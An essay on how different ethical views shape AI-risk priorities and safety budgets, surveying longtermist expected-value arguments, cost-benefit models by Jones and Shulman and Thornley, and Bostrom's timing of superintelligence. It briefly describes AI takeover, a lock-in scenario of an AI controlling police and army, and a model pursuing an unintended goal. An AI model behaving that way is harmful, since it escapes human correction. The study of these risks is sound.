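# AI Risk Priorities under Person-Affecting, Discounting and Tradition-Based Ethics

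## The astronomical-stakes argument and three ways to reject it

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how much effort those risks deserve and which should come first. They disagree partly about facts, such as how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and partly about ethical questions: whose welfare counts, whether it counts for less when it comes late, and whether welfare is all that counts. The best-known argument for making AI safety a top priority, the astronomical-stakes argument, holds that even a tiny cut in existential risk outweighs other goods because so many future lives depend on it. This argument depends on particular answers to those ethical questions. It is central to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority today.

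The risk in question is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity will end at some point, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

Many people reject a moral premise of the argument. Some hold that nobody loses anything when happy people never come into existence. Others give less weight to welfare the later it comes. Still others think that duties arise from inherited practices and institutions and can't be reduced to a sum of welfare.

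### The calculation

The argument's most famous numbers come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which considers the unused resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have outlined but not built, the matter and energy around one star could support about 10⁴² computer operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support about 10²⁵ simulated people at a time, and the whole supercluster about 10³⁸. If each person lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10²⁹ lives. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, Bostrom also assumed ten billion biological humans around each star, which still puts the loss above 10¹³ lives a second.

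Bostrom concluded from those figures that a standard utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict, even though the figures look like a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human decisions can move the date of settlement by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

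In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill later quantified the argument using the expected number of future lives. This weights each possible number of lives by its probability, just as a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley 2021), a shorter version for general readers, supposes a 0.1% chance that humanity survives on Earth for another billion years, with ten billion people in each century. That possibility alone yields 10¹⁴ expected lives, over 10,000 times the number of people now alive.

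The argument also needs an estimate of how much a donation reduces the risk. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. On these minimum figures, $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, and $100 cuts it by one part in a trillion. Multiplying that last figure by the number of future lives gives the value of a $100 donation. For comparison, bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

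| Greaves and MacAskill's estimate | Expected future lives | Assumptions behind it | Value of $100 for AI safety, in lives saved | Multiple of bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | Some small chance of settling the galaxy | 1 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | One chance in a billion of settling the Solar System; no digital minds | 1 million | 40 million |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | Ten billion lives a century, on Earth only, for a million years | 100 | 4,000 |

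Some of these inputs are better supported than others. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe is cautious by the standards of the field. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave 5%. The claim about what $1 billion achieves is a judgement, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They also made it in 2021, when the one major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it, and a billion dollars does less good once others have funded the best projects. With the restricted population estimate, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and a 0.001% proportional cut per $1 billion, the value of $100 falls to 0.001 lives, less than it would achieve if spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable but grant that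 this is contentious.

A person can also accept all the ethics and dispute the population figure. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the risk of extinction recurs every century. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, humanity must keep that risk below about two in a million per century, and nobody alive can do much about the risk in the year 500,000. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%. If it stayed at 20%, humanity could expect about four more centuries after this one, or 40 billion lives instead of 10¹⁴, and Greaves and MacAskill's $100 would save 0.04 lives, hardly more than if it were spent on bednets. The astronomical figures return if risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, so the argument depends heavily on whether it will. *Instrumental convergence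 and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if the case for AI as the leading existential risk is weak, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes.

### The moral premises

Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, trace the argument to two claims. The first, "astronomical stakes", is that the vast majority of expected lives lie in the far future and are good. The second, "generalized totalism", is that social value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, whenever they occur. This second claim combines two premises that different people reject: that it is a loss if a happy life never exists, and that a later life counts as much as an earlier one. Both premises rest on the assumption that duties depend on total welfare.

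Totalism is the view that outcomes are better when they contain more total welfare, so adding happy people improves an outcome. The textbook entry *Population Ethics* stresses that on this view having a happy child is good in itself, apart from any joy the child brings to others. Extinction would therefore mean the loss of all the welfare in the lives that would have followed.

On a person-affecting view, we have no duty, other things equal, to create people merely because their lives would be good. Narveson held that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy but not to making happy people. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* illustrates the difference with two ways to donate $4,500. Giving it to a malaria charity saves a child who goes on to live 70 more good years. Giving it to a group that works on nuclear and biological threats raises humanity's chance of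 surviving the century by 10⁻¹⁶. If 10¹⁷ good lives of 70 years would follow, the expected gain is 700 years. A totalist prefers the second donation. But the child exists whatever the donor does, while nearly all of the 700 years would go to people who might never exist, and on a person-affecting view, failing to create them wrongs no one.

Person-affecting views usually rest on the claims that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Their adherents differ over whose welfare gets full weight. Some count only people alive now. Others count all necessary people, who will exist whichever option is chosen, but not contingent people, who exist only under some options. Most make an exception for awful lives, and hold that the prospect of such a life is a reason not to create it. They also disagree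 about cases in which a choice determines who is born, such as when a couple can have either a child with welfare 100 or a different child with welfare 1. On a "narrow" view, either choice is permissible, because neither child would exist otherwise. On a "wide" view, the two children count as counterparts, and the couple must have the child with the better life. Thornley argues that person-affecting views ultimately fail because, in imagined cases where one person splits into two, they either run into versions of totalism's own problems or stop being person-affecting in any real sense.

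Discounting adds up everyone's welfare, as totalism does, but gives later welfare less weight. Pure time preference means doing this only because the welfare comes later, usually by a yearly percentage. It differs from the ordinary reason for preferring a pound today, which is that people expect to be richer later and will then get less from each pound. Greaves and colleagues reject pure time preference by arguing that if we could spare either one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years, we should surely spare the two. Some philosophers reply that it is legitimate to favour one's own contemporaries.

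At a discount rate of 1% a year, a year of life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as a year of life now. Bostrom thought the argument could survive some discounting, whereas Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate defeats it. They are right about Bostrom's own scenario, at least if the rate is constant. Light takes tens of millions of years to cross the Virgo Supercluster, and over such a period a 1% yearly discount reduces the value of any population that could fit there to practically nothing.

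Tradition-based ethics grounds duties in inherited practices, institutions, communities or religious teaching. The eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between past, present and future. A modern defence, *A Partnership for the Ages*, derives from this idea obligations to leave the world a decent place and to respect the legacy of the dead. In *Longtermism and its Limits*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Jordan Walters uses funerals as an example. Americans typically pay $7,000 to $12,000 for one. By Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, giving even $7,000 to AI safety instead would do as much good as saving 7,000 lives. Most people would still bury their dead, and Walters suspects that they are responding to a real duty, though he admits that the case is mostly an appeal to intuition.

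People who reject the astronomical-stakes argument can still care about extinction. Samuel Scheffler's lecture *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015) traces concern for future generations to existing attachments and to a conservative wish to sustain what we value. Someone with that motive has strong reason to want humanity to survive, but the reason does not grow in proportion to the number of people the galaxy could hold.

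### Five groups of intervention

The work that might reduce harm from AI falls into five groups.

Alignment research is work to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the model kept heading right. In a typical project, researchers look for training methods that prevent such errors in systems powerful enough to resist correction.

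Safeguards against misuse address the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons. One example is better laboratory techniques for recognising an engineered pathogen and identifying its maker, which would deter some attackers.

Lock-in is a state in which one set of values, rulers or institutions becomes extremely hard to change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could achieve it by training an AI to enforce a constitution, giving it control of the police and army, storing copies in several places, and periodically reloading the original to check that its successors have not drifted. The essay also endorses a looser definition, on which lock-in happens when the range of likely long-run outcomes narrows sharply, even if society keeps changing within that range. A law against placing soldiers and police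 under AI systems loyal to a single leader could help prevent lock-in.

Slowing or timing development means changing when powerful systems arrive. Companies and countries in a race have reason to cut corners on safety, and they would have less reason to if they agreed to hold back a system until its safety tests were complete.

Protecting cultural practices means preserving languages, rituals, crafts and institutions while AI changes the conditions that have sustained them. For example, a school district might keep paying people to teach a minority language even when AI tutors in English cost far less.

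A totalist who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's figures would put alignment research and the prevention of lock-in at the top. Greaves and MacAskill treat an AI takeover and a dictatorship entrenched by AI as comparable dangers, and they claim that this part of their case survives a change of population ethics. The proposals for preventing lock-in are less mature, however. Forethought warns that nobody has deeply vetted the ones it lists in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Slowing AI development would come close behind, provided it lowers the risk. By Bostrom's exchange rate, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by more than one in a billion.

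Misuse ranks lower because most attacks would leave survivors who could rebuild. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on preventing pandemics is worth 200 million, 200 or 0.02 lives on their three population estimates, each 5,000 times less than the same sum spent on AI safety. This probably overstates the gap, since they priced a broad $250 billion improvement in health systems rather than work aimed at engineered pathogens. Cultural practices come last because a totalist values them only for the welfare they produce.

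### How much to spend, and on what

The choice of moral view affects both how much to spend on AI risk and what to spend it on. Totalism tends to favor very high spending. Thornley calculates that a strict expected-value totalist would have all eight billion living people accept lives barely worth living in exchange for less than a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of a long, good future. Shulman and Thornley say the argument "overshoots" and conclude that no democratic government could base its policy on it. Many longtermists make much weaker claims. Greaves and Tarsney observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and that a case for spending the next billion dollars does not justify spending the next trillion.

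Bostrom's own treatment of person-affecting utilitarians shows both changes, first in the amount at stake and then in the target. If no one now alive will see the stars settled, extinction matters because it would cut an average of 40 years from the lives of the six billion people then alive. Bostrom placed a loss of that size in the same range as world poverty and disease, making it very important but no longer dominant. If some living people might survive to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, they also have a reason to want it soon, before they die of old age, so slowing development becomes a lower priority.

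Rejecting the astronomical-stakes argument need not change how much one thinks should be spent on reducing catastrophic risks. Shulman and Thornley argue that even a government that counted only its living citizens, and gave no weight to 10²⁴ future lives, should spend far more than governments do now, and on many of the dangers that concern totalists. Someone moved by duties to the dead might agree with a totalist about how much to spend on alignment research but refuse to take the money from memorials.

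## How much to spend if only people alive today count

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the eight billion people alive today, so even someone who gives no weight to future generations can ask how much it is worth paying to reduce that risk. Economists have a standard way to answer, because governments face the same question when they regulate cars or air pollution.

One way to decide how much to spend is to use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Agencies infer it from what people say they would pay to avoid small risks, or from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the figure American agencies use.

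By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. The Stanford economist Charles Jones builds on this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many AI researchers think the risk from AI is larger.

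### Jones's model

Jones models a typical person who divides their income between consumption and AI safety work. AI arrives whatever this person does, unlike in the 2024 work, where Jones asked how much risk faster growth would justify. After about ten years, there is a single moment of danger when everyone either dies or survives. The more people have spent on safety by then, the more likely they are to survive.

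The best budget is the one at which the last dollar for safety does as much good as the last dollar for consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the size of the risk, and η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, V is about 180. Jones suggests 0.01 for η and 1% for δ as cautious values. The product of η, δ and V is then 1.8%, so a country should spend nearly 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

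That shortcut holds η and δ fixed, although both change as spending grows. The full model therefore specifies how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the risk starts at 1%, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, taking the risk to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would take it to 0.625%. Jones also assumes that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. He lowers the value of life somewhat as well, because a person who is 40 today will have fewer years left to lose when the danger comes.

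With these inputs, people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years. Jones then varies one input at a time:

| Case | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
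| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Only the last case counts people not yet born. It adds one generation the same size as the present one. Jones values each of their whole lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so the amount at stake triples.

Nobody knows the true inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2% for the initial risk and $5 million to $15 million for the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in 33.1% of them.

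The best budget is zero when even the first dollar of safety work does less good than a dollar of consumption. Jones's approximate test multiplies the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP, by the fraction of that risk that one year's GDP would remove and by the number of years available. If the result is below one, the best budget is zero. The baseline gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 10, or 3. If safety work were five times less effective, the result would fall to 0.6. The best budget is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1%, or if the risk is serious but spending can barely reduce it. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10%, only 12.8% of runs gave zero and the average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP. The 33.1% figure therefore reflects the ranges Jones chose and is not an estimate of the chance that safety spending is useless.

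These percentages seem inconsistent with the value of life the model assumes. In the baseline, each American gives up 15.8% of income for ten years, about $134,000 in all, and everyone's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The mismatch arises because the model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but counts only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If both cover ten years, the factor of ten drops out of the test for zero spending. The baseline result is then 0.3 instead of 3, and the best budget is zero. Slides that Jones presented in August 2025 repeat the original formula and results.

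A large AI safety budget could still be justified if safety work is much cheaper than the baseline assumes. The baseline is very pessimistic. It assumes that spending a whole year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point.

### Doubts about the inputs

The economist Danial Lashkari, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but questions most of its parts. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari challenges the comparison with Covid. Doctors could count the pandemic's deaths and economists could measure what the response cost, whereas AI catastrophes are more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari suggests climate change as another parallel. Its course is more predictable, and the United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP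 on limiting it, far less than Jones's average for AI.

The risk estimates are another weak point. Jones relies partly on a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, and Lashkari lists reasons to distrust such surveys: people judge small probabilities badly, and the wording of a question affects the answer. Lashkari also quotes critics who think that people already worried about extinction framed this survey. These criticisms matter less for Jones's baseline, which assumes a 1% risk, while the survey's median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But if the true figure were 0.1%, the right amount to spend under Jones's own test would be zero.

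Lashkari also doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how to develop AI. Most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies build these systems or how quickly. No country could usefully spend anything like 8% of GDP on hiring safety researchers. Much of the cost would have to be income that people give up because AI arrives later or does less, just as most of the 4% in the pandemic was economic activity that never took place.

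Jones's model has a single decision at the start, whereas governments will learn more about the danger as AI develops and can adjust their budgets, which can be a reason to hold some money back. But people who dislike acting on unknown odds may prefer to plan for the worst plausible risk, which would usually raise the budget. The model also leaves out disasters that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models of this kind assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without analyzing what incentives it would have to do so.

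Using a second economic model, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a benevolent planner would also give up a large amount, at least 10% of consumption every year, to avoid a risk of only about 1%. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". However, their planner compares a risky future with one in which the payments guarantee safety and AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year. The 10% is therefore what complete safety would be worth in a very rich future, and it doesn't show whether any amount of research could achieve that safety.

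### The case for governments

Shulman and Thornley avoid some of these difficulties by asking the narrower question of whether a particular package of measures would pass the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to regulations. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next century, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. On those figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these disasters in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

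The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Shulman and Thornley judge that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Agencies also discount later benefits. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit would be worth $646 billion if it all came at the end of the ten years, which is still more than the package would cost. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

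These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. The result depends mostly on the size of the cut, which Shulman and Thornley judged rather than measured. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours, and they find it plausible that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

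Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley list in their package, about $300 billion is for defences against biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The AI portion is easy to justify on its own. By the same cautious arithmetic, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.0016 percentage points, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies that it would lower it by 0.01 points.

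Following Jones's advice to spend at least 1% of GDP would cost the United States more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Shulman and Thornley's AI budget comes to about $1 billion a year. Both works conclude that governments spend far too little, but Jones recommends about 300 times as much as Shulman and Thornley.

They disagree just as sharply about how effective spending is. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to reduce catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points, whereas on Jones's baseline assumptions, reducing AI risk by the same amount would cost about $10 trillion. If AI risk responds to spending as Shulman and Thornley think catastrophic risk in general does, Jones's model, with costs counted over all ten years, recommends spending about 1.3% of GDP a year, close to Jones's headline figure. This gives the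 headline figure some support, but it relies on a guess about effectiveness that Jones did not make.

Governments have to do much of this work because private incentives are weak. Jones told Gilson that each AI company faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's self-interested choice leaves everyone worse off. A company that slows down gives up its lead, while most of the danger remains because its rivals carry on. Citizens face a milder version of the problem. Shulman and Thornley point out that it is in few people's interest to work for a safer world, even though many would benefit from one, because the person who does the work bears much of the burden and gets only a small part of the benefit.

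### What longtermists would still want

Shulman and Thornley believe this ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on astronomical stakes. Their main reason is that the measures that best protect humanity's long-term future, such as AI safety research and early detection of new pathogens, are also cheap ways to save lives soon. A government that cared only about its living citizens would therefore fund them.

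Their other reason is that protective measures make one another less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys civilisation, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the chance of an outbreak would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point, but by only a quarter of a point if a monitoring system had already halved the chance that an outbreak destroys civilisation. By the time a government has funded everything that passes the cost-benefit test, further measures have less risk left to remove. This is plausible, but Shulman and Thornley illustrate it with invented numbers and do not estimate how fast the returns fall in practice.

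Some measures that longtermists want fail the test, most clearly refuges. A well-stocked bunker might allow a few thousand people to rebuild civilisation, which matters enormously to a totalist, but it would do almost nothing for the billions outside. Very expensive precautions also fail, such as paying researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies. Shulman and Thornley would let the public decide how much to spend on such measures. Cost-benefit analysis can include what citizens are willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments, so if Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

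Counting only living people also changes the priorities among the five groups of intervention. On this view, a disaster that kills five billion people is more than half as bad as one that kills eight billion, even if the survivors recover. Safeguards against misuse therefore become a top priority alongside alignment research. Shulman and Thornley describe a similar shift for nuclear war. Ord thinks a nuclear war this century is fifty times more likely than one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

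Preventing lock-in matters less than it does to a totalist, because only the decades that living people would spend under a bad regime count. Slowing development is harder to rank, because its priority depends on what living people stand to gain from AI. Jones takes the arrival of AI as given, and Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of new cures for disease. Cultural practices count to the extent that living people value them. That gives them some protection, whereas Shulman and Thornley list art and culture among the things that a strictly longtermist government would cut.

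### The test for a donor

A government using cost-benefit analysis asks whether a programme is worth more to its citizens than it costs. A donor also needs to know whether the same money would do more good elsewhere, and it is hard to do more good with it than by buying malaria nets.

On Greaves and MacAskill's minimum figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If such a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the money saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bednets are cheaper, at $4,000 per life saved. The charity evaluator GiveWell gives a more recent figure in *Our Top Charities*, an average of $5,500 for the nets it funded between 2022 and 2024, which is still less than half the figure for AI safety.

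But the 0.001-point reduction is based on an initial risk of only 0.1%, and Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to say 1 to 10%. If the risk is 1% and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the money saves 800,000 people at $1,250 each, which is less than it costs to save a life with nets. At the older price of nets, the two options break even when the initial risk is about 0.3%. A small change in the estimated risk can therefore reverse the choice, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

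Counting lives rather than years of life also makes AI safety look better compared with malaria prevention, because malaria mostly kills children under five, who have far more years to lose than the average person. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) counted years instead. The average person alive was 38 and world life expectancy was 70.5, so Lewis estimated that extinction would lose each person 32.5 years, or 247 billion years in all. Lewis then assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes, spread evenly over the century, and supposed that spending $1 billion a year would lower that risk by a hundredth. After allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, Lewis estimated an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

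The table puts these estimates on a common scale by assuming 70 more years of life for a child saved from malaria and Lewis's figure of 32.5 years for everyone else.

| Use of the money | Cost per life | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | $4,000 to $5,500 | $57 to $79 |
| AI safety, initial risk of 0.1% | $12,500 | $385 |
| AI safety, initial risk of 1% | $1,250 | $38 |
| All extinction risks, Lewis's average | $299,000 | $9,200 |

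Measured in years, the advantage of AI safety in the more favourable case shrinks from about three or four times to about two times or less. Lewis counts the same people but reaches a far worse figure than either estimate for AI because the empirical assumptions differ. In Lewis's calculation, a billion dollars buys a tenth of the risk reduction that Greaves and MacAskill expect, and allowing for uncertainty raises the average cost further. Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is a good buy compared with extra health spending in rich countries, but probably not the best one for a donor who holds a person-affecting view.

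If only people alive today count, the timing of a catastrophe also matters. One in 2090 would be a much smaller loss than one in 2030, because most of today's adults will have died of something else by then. The $12,500 figure isn't adjusted for this, even though Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% covers the whole century, so the figure is too favourable unless most of the risk falls in the next couple of decades. A view that counts all necessary people is less sensitive to timing. Lewis gives the example of a bomb with a thousand-year timer. If the people it kills would have existed whether or not someone planted it, their deaths count in full.

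Later estimates by effective altruists, who try to direct money to where it does the most good, make spending on AI risk look more cost-effective. One assumes that $100 million a year for 30 years would cut the risk from 10% to 9.9%, which works out at $375 per life saved. Others, for existential risks in general, range from $125 to $1,250 per life, compared with $4,500 for the best global health charities. The person who compiled these figures nevertheless judged existential risk and global health roughly equal, because the estimates for existential risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The $125 to $1,250 range is especially weak evidence because it began as a proposal for how much donors should be willing to pay for a given cut in risk, and nobody had shown that projects at that price existed.

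Returns also fall as spending grows, and Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether their argument would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its GDP on such causes. A donor today needs to know what the next project will achieve, which may be much less than past projects achieved on average.

The case for public spending still holds, because governments will pay far more to save a life than a donor needs to. By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, $1 billion for AI safety saves about 3,300 Americans in expectation, at roughly $300,000 each. A government that will pay $7 million or more to save a citizen should accept that price, even if it ignores everyone abroad. A donor who counts people everywhere pays only $12,500 a life for the same work, but can save a child from malaria for less than half as much. The same person could therefore consistently vote for a large public programme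 on AI safety and give their own money to bednets.

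## When people alive today should want superintelligence

The budgets in the last section covered what it is worth paying to reduce the danger from AI. People alive today may also have a great deal to gain from superintelligence, including much longer lives. About 170,000 of them now die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs that gain against the risk that the technology kills everyone. He considers when existing people should want superintelligence to arrive, setting aside future generations and exotic matters such as aliens and simulated worlds.

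Bostrom's main analogy for building superintelligence is a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient can refuse the operation, but the disease will then kill them. Likewise, if no one ever builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will still die, most within a few decades.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch goes well, medicine cuts everyone's yearly risk of death to about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies immediately. A launch with probability x of disaster therefore gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

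Almost all of that tolerance for risk comes from the life expectancy of 1,400 years after launch. If it were only 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would rise to 67%.

The 97% figure also results partly from comparing building superintelligence with never building it. Few people who want to slow AI down ask for it never to be built, so the practical choice is when to build it. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seem to favour building it eventually, according to Bostrom.

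### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom's second model assumes that the probability of disaster falls by a fixed percentage each year. It is then best to launch when the probability has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The continuous rate at which safety progress reduces the risk is r. If the risk falls by 5% a year, r is 0.051 and p* is 32%. Another year of research saves more expected life than that year's deaths take away only if the risk is above p*.

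The best delay is longest at intermediate values of r. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, so it is better to launch while most people are still alive to benefit. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. When the initial risk is low, there is usually no reason to wait. At an initial risk of 5%, an immediate launch is best unless the risk is falling by more than a third every year.

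Bostrom then adds three refinements. The table applies the formulas to an initial risk of 50%, adding one refinement in each column.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay, all years equal | With a 3% discount rate | Life after launch also twice as good | Extra years also worth less and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 15.3 years | 5.7 years | 9.1 years |
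| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 7.8 years | 5.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

The first refinement adds a pure time preference of 3% a year. Discounting shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, but barely reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon. People who discount should therefore want a later launch, sometimes much later.

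A better quality of life after launch can reverse this. If life after launch is twice as good as life now, someone who discounts the future wants the good years to start early, because each year of delay makes them count for less. With safety improving by 5% a year, the same 3% discount rate shortens the best delay from 8.5 years to 5.7. Discounting begins to shorten the delay when life after launch is about one and a half times as good as life before it.

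There is a limit to how much the quality of life after launch can matter. Even if that life were infinitely good, a person facing a 60% risk that falls by 5% a year should wait until the risk reaches 52%, because they benefit only if they survive to enjoy it.

Finally, extra years may be worth less the more of them a person already has. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Health economists have estimated how fast the value of additional years declines, and on Bostrom's middle estimate a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. This makes people more cautious, but it lengthens the delays in the table by at most a few years.

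Diminishing returns matter far more when the benefit is higher income. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone in any given year. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, the annual risk of extinction is 1%, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. As people grow richer, another 10% means less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have faced a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefits of income fade faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, they should stop after four or five years, having faced a total extinction risk of about 4%.

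Jones's answer changes if AI also makes people live longer, because lower mortality greatly increases the total risk worth taking, as Bostrom notes in reviewing this work. Comfortable people would risk little for a bigger house, but they might risk a lot to avoid dying of cancer. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth.

### Why the best pause comes last

It is unrealistic to assume that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Before a dangerous system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have the dangerous system, they can test it under controlled conditions, adjust it and use its abilities to speed up their work.

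Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into phases. Progress is moderate until the system is ready, very rapid for the next few weeks or months, and still fast for about another year. It then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years, and finally becomes very slow as only the hardest problems remain.

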